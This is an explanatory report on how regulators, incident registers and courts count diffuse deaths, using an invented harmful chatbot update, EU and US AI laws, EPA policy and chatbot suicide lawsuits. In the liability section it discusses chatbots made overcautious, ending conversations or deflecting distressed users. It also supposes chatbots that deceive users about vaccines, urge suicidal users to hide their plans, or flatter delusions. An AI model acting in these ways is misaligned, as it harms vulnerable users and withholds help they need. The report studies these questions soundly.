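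New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives its original threshold as 100 or more deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's definition, including the threshold of 50 people, the single-incident requirement and the three kinds of behaviour. The lower threshold doesn't change the result for the 500 deaths, which exceed both numbers but don't meet the other conditions.

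New York's law sets a shorter deadline for reporting an incident, 72 hours, and leaves more room for change. Its new AI office can add reporting requirements and, from 2028, must publish an annual report that includes any changes to the law it recommends. California's Department of Technology will review each year only the SB 53 definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

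### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, including the death of a person. A single death is enough, and the definition doesn't require the victim to be identified.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply this definition to high-risk AI systems. It lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, which fits the update well. An incident counts as a cause if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred or probably would not have occurred. Read literally, this test includes deaths that the system only brought forward, so it comes closer to counting etiologic cases than excess cases. Indirect causes count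 too, as when an AI system wrongly rates a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses the illness.

The result depends on whether regulators apply this test to each death or to all of them together. Any one of the 400,500 deaths would almost certainly have happened without the update, so no death passes the test on its own. It is practically certain, though, that some of the deaths would not have happened. The guidance doesn't settle which reading is right, but its medical examples all concern one patient and one mistake.

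The Commission's examples of discrimination, by contrast, include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission wants companies to report such violations of fundamental rights only when they are large in scale. It therefore already treats a pattern of discrimination as an incident, and it could do the same for a pattern of deaths by adding a sentence to the final guidance.

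Even on the broader reading, the procedure suits a death with a date and a place. A company has 10 days from learning of a death to notify the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. The deadline is two days if the incident is also a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. The Commission gives public health as an example. The 500 deaths could qualify, but only if the company had broken another EU rule and regulators had already accepted the deaths as a serious incident.

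The reporting duty also covers only high-risk systems, such as AI that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't one. For AI in medical devices, these reports cover only violations of fundamental rights. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed the high-risk rules. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the duty's start date as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those in regulated products. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives August 2026, but the duty has little effect until the rules defining high-risk systems apply.

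### General-purpose models and the code of practice

A chatbot is more likely to come under the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus didn't delay these rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a 10-day deadline for reporting a death "or reasonable suspicion of causality". Companies may group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. Reasonable suspicion is an easier test than probable cause, and a good study could meet it. But the 500 deaths have no identifiable earliest case from which to count the 10 days.

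The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to covering diffuse harm. It commits signatories to monitor their models after release, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health. But a systemic risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and a company could say that bad medical advice comes from a lack of capability. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list doesn't include deaths from slightly worse advice, so a company would have to identify that risk itself.

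Mengesha and colleagues add that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to analyse the monitoring data, so a company could comply by reading complaints without ever comparing death rates before and after an update. They also object that incident reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. Authorities in 27 countries could each receive a few puzzling cases without anyone adding them up. The Omnibus partly fixes this. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will receive the serious incident reports of companies whose products run on their own general-purpose models.

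### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban covers likely harm and effects on groups, so a regulator wouldn't need to find a particular victim and could use statistical evidence more easily than under the reporting rules.

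But the article doesn't specify the baseline for "otherwise". Suppose 100 parents talk to a chatbot that deceives them about a vaccine, and 30 refuse it. Perhaps 20 would have refused with no information, 28 after an evening of anti-vaccine posts on social media, and 15 after talking to an honest chatbot. The chatbot then accounts for 10, 2 or 15 extra refusals, depending on the baseline. Tappin raises the same question about what a chatbot replaces, but here the answer could decide whether a product is legal. An honest version of the same chatbot seems the best baseline for a ban on deception, since it separates the effect of the deception from the other effects of talking to a machine.

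The ban doesn't reach the 500 deaths, because the update made the chatbot worse at medicine without making it manipulative.

| Rule | Trigger based on deaths | Do the 500 deaths meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, through one of three behaviours | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | No |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from 2027 | A death that an incident or malfunction led to | Only if regulators consider the deaths together, and the chatbot is high-risk |
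| EU rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | A death, or reasonable suspicion that the model led to one | Possibly, on the same condition |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Significant harm, actual or likely, from a manipulated decision | No |

### Registers of cases

Public registers collect incidents whether or not a law requires anyone to report them. Volunteers send news articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. The monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to an incident. Wikipedia also lists deaths linked to chatbots and describes each case.

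These registers don't show how many people used a product without coming to harm. News reports describe what happened to somebody, and companies seldom publish detailed usage figures. Ten deaths among a million users and ten among a billion look the same in a list. If the number of entries doubles, the product may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested in it.

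Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to appear in a register. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and record the incident. The record must reach a person who reports it, the register must pick up the report, and the case must fit the register's definition. If half of the cases passed each filter, one in 64 would appear. The 500 deaths would stop at the second filter because nobody could connect any of them with the chatbot, so better reporting later wouldn't help. The choice of cases also depends on a small number of people. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors sent in 84% of submissions, mostly after coming across a story while reading.

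Entries in an incident register can cover very different amounts of harm. In *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, the OECD counts a Danish study of 54,000 psychiatric patients as one incident, just as it would count a single suicide. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, chatbots have "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides, but the patients' medical notes can't establish that. The entry also omits the patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive. In *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits*, the OECD counts several lawsuits and a general pattern of harm in the United States as one incident.

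A single event can also appear several times. Mengesha's team searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor groups articles over only four days, so a lawsuit months after a death can become a new incident.

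### Estimating harm and use separately

To make up for the missing count of users, Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing the trends. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what time. Each estimate then belongs to one of four tiers:

| Tier | Basis of the estimate |
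|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash reports filed with a regulator |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | No estimate, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree |

Overall confidence is the same as confidence in the weaker estimate. The trend is "escalating" if use and harm per use both rise, "mitigating" if use rises while harm per use falls, "concentrating" if use falls while harm per use rises, and "receding" if both fall.

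Abstaining in the fourth tier is a useful discipline. The earlier estimate of deaths from chatbot health advice ran from about 4 to 6,700, a factor of about 1,600, so it would fail the framework's limit. The estimate for vaccine-sceptical headlines, 150 to 14,000 deaths, spans a factor of 96 and would just pass, which suggests the limit is generous.

Mengesha's team tried the method on Americans' chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and the team assumed this rate held for every chatbot. They multiplied it by the estimated number of American users, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They based the share of bad responses on OpenAI's tests, using roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

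| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The result is "mitigating" because each conversation became safer while the total number of bad responses rose. In a simulation that varied the inputs, the probability was 59% for "mitigating", 10% for "escalating" and 32% for a trend too unclear to classify.

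The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably much too high, because OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult conversations. The trend is more reliable, as long as the degree of exaggeration stayed about the same.

Yearly totals also don't show that the rise had reversed by the end of 2025. The total for 2025 was two-thirds higher than for 2024, but on Mengesha and colleagues' own assumptions, American users had about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025. The team acknowledges that its method can't detect such reversals.

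The framework counts bad responses in this example, and nobody knows how many of them led to an injury. It also compares one year with the next, so it doesn't give a net effect, which the team agrees a full analysis would need. The framework would be useful once somebody had estimated the 500 deaths, but it couldn't discover them.

### Finding a harmed group from individual reports

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) starts from complaints by people who believe a particular system harmed them. Its method compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of the users. If women over 65 are 10% of users but file 30% of complaints, the system may be treating them worse.

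A group's members may also just complain more readily than other users, so the method needs an assumption about reporting. If the group's share of complaints is 1.75 times its share of users, and its members file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per case of harm as the average user, then their risk of harm is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

The test runs as complaints arrive. One version works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and keeps betting that the next complaint will come from that group. The odds give no expected profit unless the group's share of complaints exceeds its share of users by a chosen factor, such as two. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the method flags a group once its gambler has $290. If a group isn't over-represented by the chosen factor, its gambler will rarely reach $290,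 however long the betting goes on.

Dai and colleagues applied the betting test to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at highest risk. Detecting this from so few reports is impressive, though the researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for.

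A harder trial of the betting test used real mortgage refusals from three large American lenders and simulated complaints, with 115 groups, most of them small. When set to detect over-representation of at least 20%, the test took an average of about 400 to 640 complaints to flag a group, depending on who was most likely to complain. When set to detect at least 80%, it took about 4,600 to 16,400.

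The method detects differences between groups, so it would miss an update that harmed everyone equally. If the 500 deaths were spread evenly, each group's share of complaints would match its share of users, and the test would find nothing. It might work if the update mainly harmed people with diabetes, for example by missing ketoacidosis. If they made up 8% of users but filed 30% of complaints, and were at most twice as likely as others to report a given harm, their risk would be at least about 1.9 times the average.

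Even then, survivors or relatives would have to suspect the chatbot, and somebody would need to know what share of its users have diabetes. The method requires each group's share of users, though not the total number, and the news-based registers don't have those shares. Dai and colleagues deliberately exclude such registers and intend the method for databases tied to one system, like those for vaccines and medical devices.

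### The case for counting incidents

Incidents have advantages as legal triggers because whether a company reported one within 72 hours is a yes-or-no question. If it didn't, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company accused of failing to report an estimated number of deaths would have much more to dispute. In the invented example of health advice, the same chatbot caused 300 more deaths than a doctor would have and 100 fewer than a web search. A law based on such totals would have to specify the baseline and how much uncertainty to accept, and the company would hold most of the data.

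Incident rules also work quickly. The estimate of deaths from data centre pollution in 2023 appeared in 2026. If a regulator had waited as long to act on the chatbot update, 1,500 people would have died. One conversation log can reveal a fault within days, and if every user has the same model, the fault may affect all of them. The European Commission describes early warning as the first aim of its rules. It also argues that limiting reports to serious incidents spares authorities information that requires no action.

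A duty to report estimates could make companies less willing to produce them. If the company in the example had to report the 500 deaths only once it knew about them, it could avoid reporting by never commissioning the study.

These are good reasons to keep incident rules, but they don't justify collecting nothing else. A law could require companies to publish, every three months, how many people used a product for health advice, how often each version failed a fixed test, and when each version was released. This rule would be as easy to enforce as a 72-hour deadline, because a regulator could check whether a company had published the figures without first working out how many people had died. Researchers would then have the user counts they need to estimate the deaths themselves.

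## How regulators and courts weigh a statistical death

Regulators with an estimate of deaths still have to decide how much it is worth spending to prevent them. American agencies have done this for decades by assigning a dollar value to each expected death. Courts, however, award money to particular people, and they can't tell from an estimate who those people are.

### The value of a statistical life

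Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one expected death:

value of a statistical life = payment per person ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

Economists find out what people would pay by using surveys or studying everyday choices, such as taking a safer job or buying a safer car, according to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*.

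American agencies don't all use the same value for a statistical death. The Department of Transportation's value for 2024 was $13.7 million. The Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines start from $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which inflation alone would raise to about $11.5 million by 2024. Qiang and colleagues valued the 4.4 deaths a year from the Southaven turbines at $49 million in 2019 dollars, or about $11 million each.

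The value of a statistical life applies only to risks that are small and similar for everyone affected. Paying $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death implies a value of $10 million, but nobody would agree to die for that amount. EPA uses the same value at every age, so a death brought forward by a month counts as much as one brought forward by 40 years.

### EPA stops valuing deaths from air pollution

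In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on deaths and illnesses from fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a rule for new gas turbines, the kind of machine that powers Colossus 2. The rule was published on 15 January, with an effective date of 16 March.

In the economic analysis for the rule, EPA (2026) argues that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It objects to single figures where the evidence supports only a range, and to its own shortcut of multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average value, which ignores where the pollution is emitted. It also says the effects of pollution have become less certain as the air has got cleaner, especially below the legal limits. EPA will still estimate tons of emissions, and may return to dollar values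 once it has enough confidence in the modelling.

Some of this criticism is fair. The estimate for Southaven nearly doubled, from 4.4 deaths to 8.5, when Qiang's team used a different concentration-response function, and a national average per ton would be even cruder. That uncertainty is a reason to publish a range of 4 to 9 deaths rather than leave the deaths out, because omitting them when an agency adds up a rule's costs and benefits in dollars has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

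Resources for the Future, an American research institute, replies that EPA has published ranges and tested alternative assumptions for decades, with the approval of several scientific review panels. It also points out that the legal limit for fine particles is a policy decision and doesn't mark a safe level. When EPA lowered the limit to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, it said that studies continued to support a no-threshold relationship between exposure and harm, although it was less sure about the relationship below 8 micrograms.

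Costs are uncertain too, but EPA still put them in dollars. It estimated that the turbine rule would save companies between $34 million and $87 million overall. That range depends on the assumption that companies will build two to four of a new, more efficient type of turbine every five years. EPA also says it probably overestimated the cost of pollution controls, because it had no cost data for the cheaper ones. It counts the new turbines' fuel savings over 30 years but emissions only until 2032.

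The omission probably matters little to a comparison of this rule with the one it replaced. EPA expects the new limits to cut nitrogen oxides by 15 to 296 tons in 2032. If each of those tons would have done as much harm as a ton from the Southaven turbines, which emit about 1,900 metric tons a year, the rule would prevent less than one death in 2032.

Leaving out deaths could matter much more for rules that affect more pollution. In September 2026, EPA repealed greenhouse gas limits for power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health benefits lost to the repeal are worth more than twice the savings EPA claimed. It also estimates that the repeal and other completed or proposed rollbacks, including those for cars, would together cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, or about 5,000 a year.

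Counting deaths can sometimes favour the looser rule. In 2024, EPA estimated that tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants would bring $430 million in health and climate benefits and cost companies $860 million, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. On those figures alone, repeal was the better choice, though the estimate put no dollar value on the mercury reduction itself. EPA repealed the limits in February 2026, again without weighing the harm to public health.

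The turbine rule is still in force. Six health and environmental groups challenged it in a federal appeals court in Washington in March, according to NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*. Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry is challenging it too. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. The Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups have also asked EPA to reconsider the rule. EPA corrected technical and typographical errors in it in June.

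The groups may find it hard to win a challenge over the missing dollar values. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at the firm Bracewell who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency has to consider both costs and benefits, but that the courts haven't told it how (Bracewell, 2026).

### Is this a bias against unnamed victims?

EPA put a dollar value on what pollution controls will cost companies it can't identify, but not on the harm to people it can't identify. It says in the same analysis that it can't predict which companies will buy turbines, so it estimates their costs from past purchases. Its decision therefore doesn't seem to be just a case of officials caring less about people they can't name.

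A preference for lighter regulation explains EPA's decision to leave deaths out of its analysis better than the victims' anonymity does. EPA also left out important health benefits in several analyses during the first Trump administration, according to Resources for the Future. Still, anonymity may have made the decision easier to defend, since nobody can name the people whose deaths EPA left out.

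In *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argues more broadly that statistical victims are real people with the same rights as anyone else. She says officials take advantage of the victims' low standing to accept deaths they would never accept if the victims had names.

Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found that cost-benefit analysis doesn't systematically favour identified people. They start from a paradox raised by the philosopher John Broome. Suppose a construction project will kill one worker. If nobody knows which one, each worker might accept a modest sum for a small risk, and the project could go ahead. But if everyone knows who will die, that worker might refuse any sum, and the project would fail the cost-benefit test.

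In a numerical example of their model, two people have $100,000 each, and money is worth nothing to them if they die. A project adds an average 25% risk of death. If neither knows who is in more danger, each would want $33,333 in compensation, because a 75% chance of having $133,333 is worth as much as a certain $100,000. If they know that one of them bears the whole risk, a 50% chance of death, that person would want $100,000 and the other nothing. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 in both cases.

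Now suppose instead that both people already have a 50% chance of dying, and a treatment would raise their average chance of survival by 25 points. The effect of knowing who benefits is then reversed:

| | Nobody knows who is affected | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Total compensation demanded for the dangerous project | $66,667 | $100,000 |
| Total payment offered for the treatment | $66,667 | $50,000 |

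A $60,000 treatment would be worth buying for an unknown patient but not for a known one, which is the opposite of the public's supposed preference for rescuing people it can identify. The treatment would raise the known patient's chance of survival from 50% to 100%, but the patient has only $100,000 to spend, and paying more than half of it would leave them worse off than going untreated.

Hammitt and Treich find that knowing who is affected makes a project look better if analysts ask what people would have to be paid to give it up, instead of what they would pay to get it. They therefore look to politics to explain the public preference for saving identified people. Officials may have more sympathy for identified people or feel more legally responsible for them, small groups with a lot at stake lobby more effectively, and politicians appeal to voters' concern for people they can see.

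Heinzerling could be right, and so could Hammitt and Treich, because a method with no built-in bias can still be used selectively. At EPA, the usual method would have given the deaths a monetary value, but officials chose not to apply it. That fits Heinzerling's complaint about officials, but it is hard to reconcile with her wider opposition to pricing lives, because pricing these deaths would have made them count against the costs.

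### The death of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah

Very occasionally, a victim of air pollution is named. Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old with severe asthma, died in February 2013. She lived close to the South Circular, a busy road in south-east London. The first inquest into her death, in 2014, didn't mention air pollution.

Ella's mother, Rosamund, kept looking for an explanation. Stephen Holgate, an expert on asthma, found a striking link between Ella's many emergency hospital admissions and readings from nearby pollution monitors. The High Court ordered a new inquest, and in December 2020 the coroner, Philip Barlow, found that air pollution had contributed to her death. Ella is thought to be the first person in Britain with air pollution listed as a cause on the death certificate.

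This finding gave one family a legal conclusion about one death, but it didn't change the national estimate of deaths from air pollution, which had been in the tens of thousands a year for a decade. The finding also allowed the coroner to send the government a formal report on preventing future deaths, which recommended legally binding pollution limits based on World Health Organization guidelines. The family also sued the government and settled for an undisclosed sum in 2024.

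The new inquest was possible because Ella's illness left an unusually detailed record. She was hospitalized repeatedly over three years, so Holgate could compare bad days with better ones. Someone who dies of a first heart attack at 70 leaves no such record, even if pollution triggered the attack. The coroner also had to decide only whether pollution had contributed to Ella's death, which is closer to asking whether hers was an etiologic case than an excess one. Most claims for damages have to pass a harder test.

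### Why courts look for a doubled risk

In most civil cases, the person suing has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, a standard lawyers call the balance of probabilities. In a case about an exposure, this means there must be a more than 50% chance that the exposure caused the particular person's illness or death. This chance is called the probability of causation.

If the only evidence is a study of a population, a court might treat the claimant as a typical exposed case. The share of exposed cases that the exposure caused is (RR − 1)/RR, if excess cases are the only ones it caused. So the claimant needs:

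(RR − 1)/RR > 1/2

Multiplying both sides by 2RR gives 2RR − 2 > RR, so RR > 2, which means the exposure must more than double the risk. An American appeals court applied this test in 1995 to claims that the morning sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. The families had no evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk, and they lost.

Greenland and Robins object that the formula gives the excess fraction, which can be much lower than the real probability of causation. In their example of soldiers with leukaemia, the relative risk is 1.33 and the formula gives 25%, so none of the 24 men would win. But the same data are consistent with the radiation having harmed all of them, in which case the court would have rejected 24 valid claims.

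A relative risk of 1.33 shows only that the probability that radiation caused a man's leukaemia is at least 25%. A court that concludes the radiation probably didn't cause it is treating that minimum as the actual probability. This is true even if, as a defendant could argue, it is fair to use the lowest figure the data allow because the claimant has to prove the case.

Neither view helps people who face a slightly higher risk. In the earlier example, a product raised its users' risk of death by 5%, and about 990 of the 20,790 deaths among them were excess deaths. The formula gives each family a 4.8% probability that the product caused their relative's death. If every family sued with only this evidence, every family would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 990 deaths. A regulator who valued each death at $10 million would have counted them as a $9.9 billion loss.

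Just above a relative risk of 2, the rule has the opposite fault. Suppose 1,000 users would have died anyway:

| Relative risk | Deaths among users | Excess deaths | Families who win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1,050 | 50 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 1,900 | 900 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 2,100 | 1,100 | 2,100 |

A company whose product causes 900 deaths pays nothing, while one whose product causes 1,100 pays for 2,100 deaths. Lawsuits of this kind therefore give a company near the threshold a strong incentive to make its product slightly safer, but give a company well below it no incentive.

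### Paying by probability

Courts sometimes make exceptions. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court upheld full compensation for the family of a woman who died of mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos. Her employer's asbestos had raised her risk by only 18%, which by the usual formula is a probability of causation of about 15%. British law has a special rule for mesothelioma because claimants can rarely prove which fibres caused it.

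The United States has a compensation programme for people who worked on nuclear weapons and later got cancer. Government scientists use the worker's radiation dose, age and type of cancer to calculate a range for the probability that radiation caused the cancer. If the top of the range (the 99th percentile) reaches 50%, the worker receives $150,000 and medical care. A worker whose most likely probability is 15% can still qualify if the range is wide enough. Uncertainty therefore helps the possible victim in this programme, whereas EPA's analysis gave deaths no value because of it.

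The American programme uses probability to decide who qualifies, but then pays everyone the same lump sum. A British scheme for radiation workers, set up by nuclear employers and unions, comes closer to paying by probability:

| Probability of causation | Share of full compensation |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 100% |
| 40% to 50% | 75% |
| 30% to 40% | 50% |
| 20% to 30% | 25% |
| Below 20% | Nothing |

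Proportional liability removes the steps, because the defendant pays each claimant the full damages multiplied by the probability of causation. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted this in 2006 in the case of a smoker with lung cancer who had also worked with asbestos. An expert put the chance that asbestos was responsible at 55%, and the employer had to pay 55% of the damages.

If full damages were $1 million per death, the maker of the product with a relative risk of 1.05 would pay about $47,600 for each of the 20,790 deaths, or $990 million in total, which is the right amount for 990 excess deaths. But about 19,800 families would receive money for deaths the product hadn't caused, and the other 990 would receive less than a twentieth of what they had lost. Expert witnesses could easily cost more than $47,600 per case. A single class action would be cheaper, as would charging the company a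 levy and spending the money on prevention.

Proportional liability also misses gross harm when a product both causes and prevents deaths, because its formula counts only the net effect. If a chatbot kills 500 users and saves 600, its relative risk is below 1 and the formula awards no compensation. An ordinary court, by contrast, might order the company to pay for any of the 500 deaths that a family could prove, and it wouldn't give the company credit for the 600 lives saved.

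### The chatbot lawsuits

The families suing chatbot companies are relying on chatbot conversations as evidence, rather than on relative risks. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

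The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had bypassed its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Bowen Wan's parents followed in October 2026 with a case about medical advice.

A chat log can raise the probability that a chatbot caused a user's death far above the average for its users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot caused one in every 100 suicides among its users. Suppose it had urged the person to hide their plans in 90% of the suicides it caused, and in 0.5% of the others. Out of 10,000 suicides, it would have caused 100. Such messages would appear in the logs of 90 of those people and about 50 of the other 9,900. If a family finds such messages, the probability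 that the chatbot caused the death is then 90 out of 140, or 64%, which is enough to win. Nobody has measured how often such messages appear in the logs of people who would have died anyway, so a court has to judge the log without knowing that rate.

Families without a chat log linking the chatbot to the death would lose in court, even if the chatbot had slightly worsened the depression of thousands of users. Lawsuits therefore push companies to prevent deaths that leave such evidence.

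#### Whether liability makes chatbots worse

That pressure could harm other users. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* defends an argument by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh. A company can't tell which conversation will end in a lawsuit, and nobody will sue it over a suicide that a more helpful chatbot would have prevented. Its safest course is therefore to give out a crisis line number at any hint of distress, or to end the conversation. Miers and Yeh say this can deepen some people's shame and hopelessness, and may drive them to places with less support.

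The risk is easy to show with invented numbers:

| | Supportive chatbot | Cautious chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides caused | 10 | 2 |
| Suicides prevented | 50 | 20 |
| Net lives saved | 40 | 18 |
| Deaths that could lead to a lawsuit | 10 | 2 |

A company that cared only about lawsuits would choose the cautious version, and 22 more people would die than with the supportive one. But if the supportive version prevented only 25 suicides, it would save a net 15 lives, fewer than the cautious version. The argument depends on how many suicides each version prevents, which no trial has measured.

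Techdirt's direct evidence for prevented suicides is weak. In a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said that it had helped them avoid suicide. These are self-reports about an older product, and the study had no comparison group. Like the lawsuits, they deserve attention as evidence that an effect may exist in some people, but they can't show whether the benefit or the harm is larger.

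Miers and Yeh want a legal shield for companies that try to support distressed users. They compare it with Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Before that law, a website that moderated posts could face more liability than one that did nothing, and Techdirt sees the same perverse incentive for chatbots. The comparison is imperfect because Section 230 covers other people's words, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. A broad shield would also weaken the incentive to fix known faults, such as flattery that reinforces a user's delusion.

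A narrower rule might avoid some of both problems. Courts could ask whether the company had rejected a design that was safer for users as a whole, instead of asking only whether a conversation came before a death. A company that had tested two versions on comparable users could then use the results to defend the more supportive one, even if some users of that version had died. This would give companies a reason to run such tests, since they would have no such defence without them.
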